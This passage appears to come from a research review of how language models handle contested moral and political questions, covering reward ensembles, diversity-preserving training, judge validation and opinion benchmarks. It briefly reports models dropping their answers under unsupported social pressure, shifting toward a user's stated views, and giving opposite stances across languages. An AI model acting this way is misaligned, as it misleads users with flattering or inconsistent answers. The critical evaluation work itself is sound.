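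The team trained sets of eight reward models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM. The preferences in PersonalLLM came from model scores instead of people. On prompts not used in training, sets of two to four reward models had lower error than the best possible single model that always picks a winner. Gains became small after about six models.

This comparison sets a low bar, because Bradley-Terry and distributional reward models can already represent a 60% preference. The advantage of a set of reward models is that each one can represent a consistent point of view during later training. Halpern and colleagues didn't carry out that training. Instead, they had the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed. No one has yet tested whether eight language models trained on these rewards would express eight recognisable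 points of view.

Each additional reward model requires another round of fine-tuning, and using the whole set as intended requires a separate language model for each. A smaller set may leave out minority views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often without greatly increasing the average error. Suppose 10% of annotators disagree with everyone else on every pair. A reward model for the majority disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 10% of the time, and one for the minority disagrees 90% of the time. A rule that removed any reward model disagreeing more than five times as often as the best one would remove the minority's view.

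Halpern and colleagues themselves advise against matching the population on highly contested issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. Drawing one language model per request would also give each reader only one side, as Model B did in the car example.

### Rewarding less common answers

Spectrum Tuning restores variety through supervised examples, while inverse probability scaling, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, is meant to keep reinforcement learning from removing it. Their algorithm estimates an answer's probability from how often it appears in a group of responses, then divides the reward by that frequency. Suppose 12 of 16 responses give answer A, the other four give answer B, and all 16 receive a reward of 1. Standard GRPO makes no change, because no response scores above the average. With scaling, each A receives 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B receives 1/0.25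 = 4. B's reward is above the average of 2, so training makes B more likely.

They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers. In one type, a model receives the results of disturbing parts of a small system and proposes a diagram of causes and effects that fits them. Because each puzzle has a finite set of valid answers, the researchers could measure the share a model found over repeated attempts. They trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on about half the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

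| Puzzle type | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

FlowRL found fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three puzzle types, so it doesn't dependably produce variety. Its failure to beat DAPO in the moral dilemma experiment is therefore weak evidence about the value of variety.

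The method needs enough samples to estimate how common each answer is. With groups of only four responses, the model found 17.6% of the causal diagrams, barely more than with GRPO. The 43.9% in the table was the best result from 15 combinations of settings.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on grids, puzzles and molecules, where a program can compare answers exactly. To apply it to contested questions, a developer would need a system that recognises when differently worded responses express the same position, such as two arguments for a car ban. If the algorithm treated every wording as a separate answer, each response in a group of 16 would usually be unique. The algorithm would then multiply all 16 rewards by the same number, and GRPO's comparison with the group average would cancel the change. Scaling the rewards also can't help if the reward accepts only one position.

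### Rewarding stated probabilities

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) introduced RLCR, the method mentioned earlier that adds a Brier score to the usual RLVR reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

o − (q − o)²

where o is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. Damani and colleagues trained models on factual questions and mathematics problems, and found that RLCR made stated confidence more accurate than ordinary RLVR did, without reducing the share of correct answers.

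Those questions had correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle a contested one, but the formula gives some indication. Suppose the check asks whether a randomly drawn annotator agrees, and 60% of annotators choose A. Answering A with 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, and answering B with 40% confidence earns 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16. The best policy is therefore to answer A every time with 60% confidence. The answers are as concentrated as before, and although the user is warned that many people disagree, they still don't hear the argument for B.

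### Choosing a judge when several ratings are reasonable

Several of these experiments use a language model to score responses, and developers usually choose this judge by how often its ratings match people's. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that this method can select the wrong judge when people consider more than one rating reasonable. A later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, calls this condition "rating indeterminacy".

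The problem starts with forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every option that the rater finds reasonable. Suppose people and two AI judges rate 100 chatbot replies as toxic or not. Everyone agrees on 60 of them. On the other 40, people consider both ratings reasonable, but choose "not toxic" if they have to pick one:

| Rater | Forced choice on the 40 replies | All reasonable ratings of the 40 replies |
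| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Not toxic | Toxic, not toxic |
| Judge 1 | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Judge 2 | Toxic | Toxic, not toxic |

Under forced choice, Judge 1 agrees with people on all 100 replies and Judge 2 on only 60, so a developer would select Judge 1. With response sets, Judge 2 agrees on all 100 and Judge 1 on only 60. Judge 2 marks the same replies as ambiguous as people do, but picks a different answer when forced to choose. If the developer wants to find every reply that people could reasonably call toxic, Judge 1 will miss 40.

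Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on a dataset of online comments. The usual selection method chose a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing each comment more than one reasonable rating. They recommend asking raters to select every rating they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

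Most datasets contain only forced choices, but a developer can correct for this with some extra ratings. Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic and 70% call it not toxic. If a smaller study finds that half of those who choose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", the share who consider "toxic" reasonable is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65. A filter that removes comments when at least half of raters consider them toxic would keep this comment based on the forced choices but remove it after the correction. A developer couldn't estimate the extra 35% from forced choices alone, however many people rated the comment.

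The correction assumes that everyone who finds both ratings reasonable is equally likely to choose "toxic" when forced to pick one. This may not be true on contested questions. If people insulted by a comment tend to choose "toxic" and everyone else tends to choose "not toxic", a single correction could be wrong for both groups even if it is right on average.

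## Tests of model answers to moral questions

The first large tests of moral judgment in language models used questions with one agreed answer. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. They wanted to measure whether models knew basic moral concepts, not how models handled dilemmas. They had several workers relabel each example, discarded examples on which the workers often disagreed, and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong because readers are meant to assume ordinary circumstances, not a firefighter on a rescue. *JETHICS* (2025), a similar Japanese dataset, also excludes examples on which its annotators disagreed.

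A single answer key suits the questions in ETHICS. Few people think a teacher should let students cheat, for example, and a model that gets this wrong has a real gap. But the builders removed questions that divide people, so a high score doesn't show how a model will answer them.

### Delphi and its critics

Delphi, a system released in 2021, gave one verdict on any situation a user typed in. It called "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" OK, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes its training on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, drawn from ETHICS and several other datasets. On new examples from the same collection, Delphi matched the recorded judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

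The best-known criticism of Delphi is *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that its answers reflect what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that telling users an action is wrong is a normative claim, whatever the developers intended. They also argue that people form ethical views through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions can't replace. Their final objection is that nobody is clearly responsible for a verdict assembled from thousands of strangers' judgments, so people have no one to challenge.

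Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) compare Delphi to a famous contest in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an earlier version of the critique. In the contest, the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. Averaging worked because the ox had an actual weight for people to estimate. They point out that prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and that averaging opinions there would reproduce it.

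In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues added a section on counterarguments, including the objection that generating moral judgments reinforces norms. They still describe Delphi as predicting people's judgments, but they present it as only half of a method they take from Rawls. That method starts from people's moral opinions, then corrects widely held beliefs that conflict with principles of justice. They also argue that developers need some way to align AI systems with human values because these systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants.

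The appeal to Rawls leaves room for popular opinion to be wrong, but Delphi mostly reproduces that opinion. A user who reads "It's wrong" also sees a moral verdict rather than a prediction of what people would say, such as "About 70% of American annotators would call this wrong." A model trained by cross-entropy on every annotator's judgment could learn to estimate that percentage, so the problem lies partly in what Delphi's developers chose to collect and display.

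*Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi's answers to standard morality questionnaires tended to mirror the principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups. According to Talat and colleagues, most annotators are white and American in the source datasets that describe them.

### Dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that do divide people. It uses posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers judge their behaviour. The team collected posts from the second half of 2024 and kept the comments that said the poster was or wasn't in the wrong. Models have probably seen much of this forum in training, so the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral summary, then kept only the 7.2% of posts that the model never recognised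 as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

The team defined consensus as the share of commenters who gave the more common verdict, so it runs from 50% to 100%. They asked each model about each dilemma once per human judgment, requiring the answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and a short reason. They measured the gap between model and people as the difference between the share of model answers and the share of human judgments that were "acceptable".

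Averaged over all dilemmas, the gap was about 25 points for OpenAI's models and 22 for a panel that pooled answers from different models. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender didn't beat the panel. These averages are hard to interpret, because two imaginary models with opposite faults would also score about 25:

| Human consensus | Gap if the model always gives the majority verdict | Gap if the model tosses a coin |
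| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 45 points | 5 points |
| 65% | 35 points | 15 points |
| 75% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 85% | 15 points | 35 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 45 points |

Models matched people well when over 90% of commenters agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the gap rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the panel. This trend rules out random answering, but it doesn't show that models understand divided dilemmas less well, since a model that always picked the majority verdict would produce the same trend. The models' answers were too concentrated on one verdict, though not completely, since a model that gave the same verdict every time it was asked about a dilemma would be at least 40 points off whenever consensus was below 60%.

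The prompt probably contributed to this by telling the model to act as "an impartial moral evaluator". A person in that role who heard the same case 32 times would be expected to give the same ruling each time, whereas the commenters were 32 different people speaking for themselves.

Russo and colleagues also compared the values in people's and models' reasons, which they extracted with a language model and sorted into 60 categories. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but each group's top ten made up 81.6% of the values models mentioned and 35.2% of those people mentioned. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People more often brought up values such as inclusivity, communication and child welfare. Comparing only verdicts would miss these differences, because a model can reach the popular conclusion while leaving out much of what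 people thought relevant. Some of the difference may again come from comparing many writers with a few models following one prompt.

The team reduced the concentration without any training. For each request, it drew a set of values at random, in proportion to how often people had invoked them on that topic, and told the model to judge by those values. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. However, the value profiles came from commenters in the same dataset, so the result may not hold for other people. The 5-point gap is also surprisingly small. With 32 answers per dilemma, even a perfectly matched model would be about 7 points off by chance, unless the divided dilemmas had more comments than average.

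Reddit commenters don't represent the public well. Talat and colleagues note that Reddit users are younger and more often male than the general population, and this forum's commenters have chosen to judge strangers in public. Their verdicts aren't independent, because they can read one another's comments before replying. Commenters also read the original posts, while the models read summaries that may omit an important detail. By keeping only two verdicts, the team dropped the comments that blamed everyone or no one, which are among the forum's less one-sided answers.

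### Agreeing for different reasons

An answer key of moral verdicts doesn't record why an action is wrong, so a model can match it for reasons that people would not give. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked for such cases in 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each of the dataset's five areas. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item and gave reasons, as did seven language models.

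Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items. For everyday wrongs, annotators could choose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles two annotators shared by the number that either had chosen. If one chose respect and avoiding harm, and the other chose telling the truth and avoiding harm, the overlap would be 1/3.

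| Pairs compared | Overlap on everyday wrongs | Overlap on duties and excuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Two of the three leading models | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Models often gave different reasons from people, but people also differed from one another, and a model's reasons overlapped with a person's only slightly less than another person's did. The larger difference is that the leading models resembled one another much more than people did. Users who consult several of these models may hear much the same reasons each time.

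People and models also differed consistently in emphasis. In one item, someone says they needn't pay at a toll booth "because I stole this car". Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties, "irrelevant" was people's most common classification, at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People also appealed to promises more often than the models did.

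The five annotators came from a broadly Central European background, so these human patterns may not hold elsewhere. Machidon and colleagues add that a model's stated reasons don't necessarily show what produced its verdict. Because the items came from ETHICS, most are not questions on which people disagree.

### Changing the answer under pressure

A model that gives the same moral answer every time may still abandon it when a user objects. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested this with nine models, using 2,000 ETHICS items and 1,000 factual questions, each with options A and B. Kim and Flanigan then repeated each question with a note claiming, without argument, that experts or most respondents had chosen a particular option. The strongest version said that "award-winning authorities and leading experts" considered that option the only correct answer.

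The table shows how often models switched when the strongest notes opposed their first answer:

| Questions | First answer matched the key | First answer didn't match the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 37.1% | 36.8% |

Models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones on factual questions, but about equally readily on moral questions. Asking for brief reasoning first raised the rates at which models gave up right and wrong moral answers to about 51%, and telling the model not to conform to outside opinion lowered both rates to about 17%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

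That conclusion is doubtful because the models' first answers to the moral questions matched the key only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, it should abandon "right" and "wrong" answers equally often. The score is also suspiciously low, since Machidon and colleagues' models matched people on at least 78% of their ETHICS items, though those researchers had selected and relabelled the items. The two-option format may have led models to favour one letter. Each letter was correct half the time, so a model that always chose A would score exactly 50%.

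To check whether ambiguous items explained the result, Kim and Flanigan kept only those on which at least seven of the nine models had first given the same answer. Moral switching rates stayed close, at 34.3% and 31.7%. But this check measures agreement among models, not people, and the paper's counts imply that first answers in this subset still matched the key only about 51% of the time. If most of the models preferred the same answer letter, that alone could easily produce the required agreement.

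Models changed more than a third of their moral answers because of an unsupported claim about what others think. A model that answers the same prompt consistently may therefore still change its answer when the prompt changes. Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues put short, unrelated passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral scenarios. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant passages lowered one small Llama model's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30% on average. Pleasant and neutral passages lowered it too, so much of the effect may come from adding any text at all.

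### Forced choices and free responses

All these studies required models to choose a verdict from a short list, although some also asked for reasons. This can make a balanced model look one-sided. Asked whether it was wrong to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school, a model answering freely might say that adults don't generally owe their siblings tuition, but that the refusal would be harder to defend if the brother had enrolled because of a promise. If the same model has to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", it may choose "acceptable" every time. The test would then record complete concentration on one verdict and omit the condition about the promise.

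A forced choice can also hide one-sidedness, as it would with Model B in the car example, which matches the public's split but gives each reader only one side. Shaw and colleagues allowed three tokens (words or parts of words) for a choice between A and B, and up to 256 for a verdict with reasoning on Reddit posts. But the scenarios also differed, so their results don't isolate the effect of the format. Researchers have studied that effect more directly with political questionnaires. Rubrics for free responses, such as MoReBench's, can detect missing considerations, but they don't measure how often a model reaches each conclusion.

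### Why the cause remains unknown

Even a perfect test of a finished model would show what it answers but not why. Russo and colleagues found that when models settled on one verdict for a divided dilemma, it was usually "acceptable". Training on an answer key that recorded only majority verdicts could produce this habit. So could pretraining, since the data includes a great deal of Reddit text and the forum's users excuse posters more often than they blame them (63% of verdicts to 27%). A developer's written policy, such as one against condemning users over personal matters, could also be responsible.

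Training copies of one base model on different answers, as outlined earlier, could separate the effect of the answer key from that of pretraining. To test the effect of a written policy, developers would also have to repeat the same post-training without it. None of the tests described here made these comparisons, so their evidence of concentrated verdicts and narrow reasons doesn't show that the answer key alone caused them.

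## Tests of model answers to political questions, and what readers accept

Political questions have an advantage over moral dilemmas for testing models, because pollsters have already recorded how the public divides on many of them. Comparing a model's questionnaire answers with poll results is useful only if those answers resemble what the model writes for ordinary users, and they often don't.

### Comparing models with opinion polls

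OpinionQA, the best-known test of this kind, is a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked thousands of Americans. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the probability that nine models gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. It uses Wasserstein distance, so near misses on a graded scale lower the score less than distant ones.

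No model matched the American public as well as any of the 60 demographic groups in the polls did. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The table compares a base model from OpenAI with a later OpenAI model trained by RLHF:

| Political group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
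| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The score depends on both the direction of a model's answers and how concentrated they are. If people split 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the popular answer scores only 0.6. The RLHF model typically gave one option a probability above 99%, and its answers were close to those of a person who always gave the most common liberal or moderate view. For example, it gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than among most groups of Democrats. Its score fell with every group, including liberals, probably because its answers were so concentrated. The larger drop among conservatives suggests that the direction of its answers also changed.

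Human feedback didn't have this effect on every model. A model that another developer, AI21 Labs, tuned on human feedback scored 0.804 with moderates, and a similar base model scored 0.810. Developers also published too little about these models for readers to tell which tuned model came from which base model.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the opinions of OpenAI's tuned models best matched those of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and that OpenAI's annotators were mostly young and often had degrees. Almost none of the annotators were 65 or older, an age group whose opinions all nine models represented poorly. This fits the idea that the models learned the annotators' opinions, but the researchers couldn't test that idea because OpenAI's training data is not public.

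### What a forced choice leaves out

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tests how much a forced choice distorts political answers. It studies the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The quiz then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that had given the quiz to language models used prompts meant to make the model choose.

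Without such a prompt, three of the four GPT models in the new study gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant model gave none to about a quarter of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. The model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion in 95% of them, but only 6% were refusals, while 63% presented arguments for both sides and 22% argued for one. Forcing a choice therefore discards the responses that best show whether a model can be balanced.

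The wording of the question also changed the results. Röttger and colleagues removed random variation from the models' answers and then replaced phrases such as "your opinion" with near-synonyms. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements. The rewording moved its overall position on the quiz by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions.

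*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz as a practical tool for comparing millions of answers, which would be too expensive to collect as essays. It also cites a finding by Rozado that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. In the rewording experiment, both models stayed on the libertarian left throughout, which partly supports this finding. A questionnaire may therefore be fairly reliable for measuring which way a model's forced answers lean, but not how far. However, forced-choice questionnaires can give consistent results without showing much about what a model writes when it is free to explain.

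### Stance and consistency in newer tests

Newer tests still often give models two sides to choose between. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, about 24 issues, mostly international disputes. They then added a short argument for the opposing side, added arguments for both sides, reversed the wording, or translated the question. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs, none of these changes altered the model's stance.

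Models changed 45 stances, or about 21%, when given the opposing argument. GPT-5 first answered that demands for democracy were the main cause of the Arab Spring, then that they weren't. In disputes between countries with different languages, models' stances also reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. A person who asks in only one language might never learn that the model gives people in the neighbouring country the opposite answer.

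Alali and colleagues conclude that models almost always take a side on sensitive issues, but many of their prompts ended with a choice such as "[Russia, Ukraine]". Some of the issues, such as whether women should have the same rights as men, aren't contested in this report's sense. The study is better evidence of how easily a model's answer changes when it has to choose than of how often models take a side unprompted.

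Whether a model refuses to take a side can depend on what else is in the prompt. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave nine models neutral questions on 107 debatable issues and asked them to choose a side, with and without written arguments in the prompt. Without arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to choose on gun control 83.3% of the time. Adding any arguments, even balanced ones, sharply reduced refusals on such topics. A chatbot that searches the web before answering usually has arguments in its prompt, so a test without them may overstate how often users get a refusal.

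More realistic tests give the model ordinary requests for help and judge the full response. Many build their prompts from templates, for example by inserting a topic into "Give me a description of [X]". In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared such prompts with more natural ones written by a language model. Each method supplied 2,700 prompts about three policy issues and three conflicts. Three other language models rated the responses from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral. The table shows GPT 5.4 mini's average lean when the user was supposed to sound neutral. Negative numbers mean support for climate action or for more immigration, and positive ones mean support for Ukraine.

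| Topic | Information, template | Information, natural | Writing help, template | Writing help, natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | −1.63 | −0.39 | −1.56 | −0.06 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.46 | 0.00 |
| Russia–Ukraine | 0.79 | 0.06 | 1.36 | 0.02 |

Across all the neutral settings, responses to templates were 0.48 points from neutral on average, compared with 0.07 for natural prompts. Chalkidis attributes most of the difference to the inserted phrases. "The Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" suggests that Russia was in the wrong, and the model responded to that suggestion. The lower figure may also misstate the model's lean, because a language model wrote those prompts under instructions to sound even-handed. On climate change, a response that treats the problem as serious may reflect the evidence rather than a political lean.

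Models answer differently when users reveal their own views. When users sought information or an opinion, GPT 5.4 mini's answers shifted towards the views of those who favoured more immigration but stayed close to neutral with those who wanted less. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, presented in 2026, similarly found that models covered fewer of the views in real online discussions once a user had stated a belief. Training on preference labels could produce this behaviour if annotators reward responses that agree with them, but neither study tested the cause. Tests that use only neutral prompts will miss it.

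### Political content in training text

The direction of a model's political lean may come from its training data, without any answer key. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using models whose training data is public. They sampled hundreds of thousands of documents and had language models classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

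| Training data | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Share of documents with a political lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four pretraining datasets | 1.7 to 2.6 | 4.5% to 6.2% |
| Supervised examples for Olmo 3 | 6.3 | 2.6% |
| Preference data for Olmo 3 | 4.5 | 2.3% |

The researchers then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, grouped into eight policy areas such as migration and welfare. A stance of 1 means a model always supports a policy, and −1 means it always opposes it. They scored the training documents on the same scale by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total. The correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same directions as the finished model, though its answers were less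 consistent.

This makes pretraining a serious alternative to the answer key as an explanation of which side a model favors. It explains less well why the model's answers are so concentrated on that side, because correlation does not measure scale. Suppose the training text has stances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three policies and a model has stances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, but the model is more one-sided than the text. On the first policy, the text has 55 supporting documents for every 45 opposing ones, and the model supports the policy 65% of the time. On the third, the split is 65–35 in the text and 95–5 in the model's answers.

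Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations don't prove that the text caused the lean. Each correlation rests on only eight policy areas, and the stances of the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger.

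Their result seems to conflict with OpinionQA, where OpenAI's base models were closest to moderates and its tuned models to liberals. Both results can be right. Base models follow questionnaires poorly, so a weak lean is easy to miss, and Olmo's post-training data was more lopsided than its pretraining data. Pretraining could therefore create the lean and post-training strengthen it. Testing this would require retraining the same model on text with a different political balance.

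A developer's location may matter as well. When Alali and colleagues asked models directly about Tibet, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, supported the Chinese government's position, while most other models opposed it. Chinese training text, annotators, or rules about permitted answers could each explain the difference.

### Whether readers find their view in a response

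Some researchers test for one-sidedness within a response by asking readers whether their own view appears in it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people to reflect the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions from a set of 60, on topics such as gun control, religion and family. They wrote down their own view, then read responses from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each represented that view. Finally, they voted on statements other participants had written.

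The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if its holders rate the response at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints a model covers, averaged over the questions. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. A response that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, which would raise this response's score to about 0.66.

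The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 highest. Choosing the best of the eight responses for each viewpoint would have raised the score to 0.69. On a question about carbon emissions, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the majority who wanted more regulation, while Llama 4 Maverick represented a minority who wanted to balance regulation against the economy. Users who consult several models may therefore see more of the debate than users who consult one.

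A low score doesn't always mean a response left a view out. Someone who strongly supports gun control could read a fair paragraph supporting it, followed by one for the other side, and still feel only half represented. Small groups also make the measure unreliable. Each question had about 60 participants, so if 5% held a viewpoint, that was about three people.

The score also rises whenever a response adds another view people hold, and does not fall when it adds nonsense. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether each view is valid, as well as checking coverage, and count paraphrases of the same position only once.

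Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores for viewpoint coverage with an earlier study by Westwood and colleagues, in which people judged whether responses favoured Democrats or Republicans. Models that people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. The researchers explain that a bland, centrist response can avoid offending anyone by leaving out minority views, while a response that includes several strong views can look biased.

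This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. It is based on only seven models and 15 questions, and seven pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least as strong, positive or negative, about 36% of the time.

### Responses that both sides approve

A response can also include every view and please nobody. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral response by how much people on opposite sides of an issue approve of it. They first discard any response if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining responses form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the neutral response is the one on it for which the two sides' approval is most nearly equal.

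Both steps are necessary. A refusal might get equal approval from each side because both dislike it, but it would fail the first step if a better response existed. A strongly partisan response can pass the first step because nothing else pleases its own side as much, and then fail the second.

The study covered 20 American policy disputes that depend on values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each dispute, the researchers used a standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, to determine which side a participant was on. They then took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. They collected default responses from five models and had GPT 5.4 write three more: one for each side, and a "balanced" one with a short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

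The participants were 7,434 Americans recruited through the online service Prolific. Each read one response on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with seven statements about it, such as "I approve of this AI response". The scores below run from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree").

| Response | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the neutral response |
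| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Liberals and conservatives liked Grok's default responses almost equally, but both liked the balanced responses more, so equal approval isn't enough. On average, liberals liked the other four models' defaults more than conservatives did, but on school vouchers and hate speech, conservatives liked most of the defaults more.

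People's approval fell surprisingly little when they read a balanced response instead of one that agreed with them. The average dropped from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected the balanced format altogether, writing of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

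Stray and colleagues report that every issue had a type of response scoring above 0.60 with both sides, which they describe as high approval. A score of 0.60 is more modest than it sounds, because "neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75. The average would be 0.60 if 60% of readers were neutral and 40% agreed. The top responses on school vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70 on both sides.

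The balanced responses also differed from the defaults in their fixed, short format, and at least one participant praised a balanced response for being "short and to the point". A fairer test would give one-sided and balanced responses the same length and layout as the defaults.

Approval from both sides also doesn't show that a response is true, since the response could repeat a mistake they share. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing disputes about values. They also hypothesise that people will punish false claims made against their own side. They leave factual controversies to future work.

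The results matter for training because an annotator's politics doesn't have to determine which response they prefer. If both sides rate a balanced response highly, a reward model trained on their pooled preferences could learn to favour it, provided annotators see one.

### Rules for political answers

GPT 5.4's default responses scored 0.12 higher with liberals than with conservatives. When the researchers asked the same model for a paragraph on each side, the gap shrank to 0.01. Its training hadn't changed, so the model still had the ability to present the other view despite its default lean.

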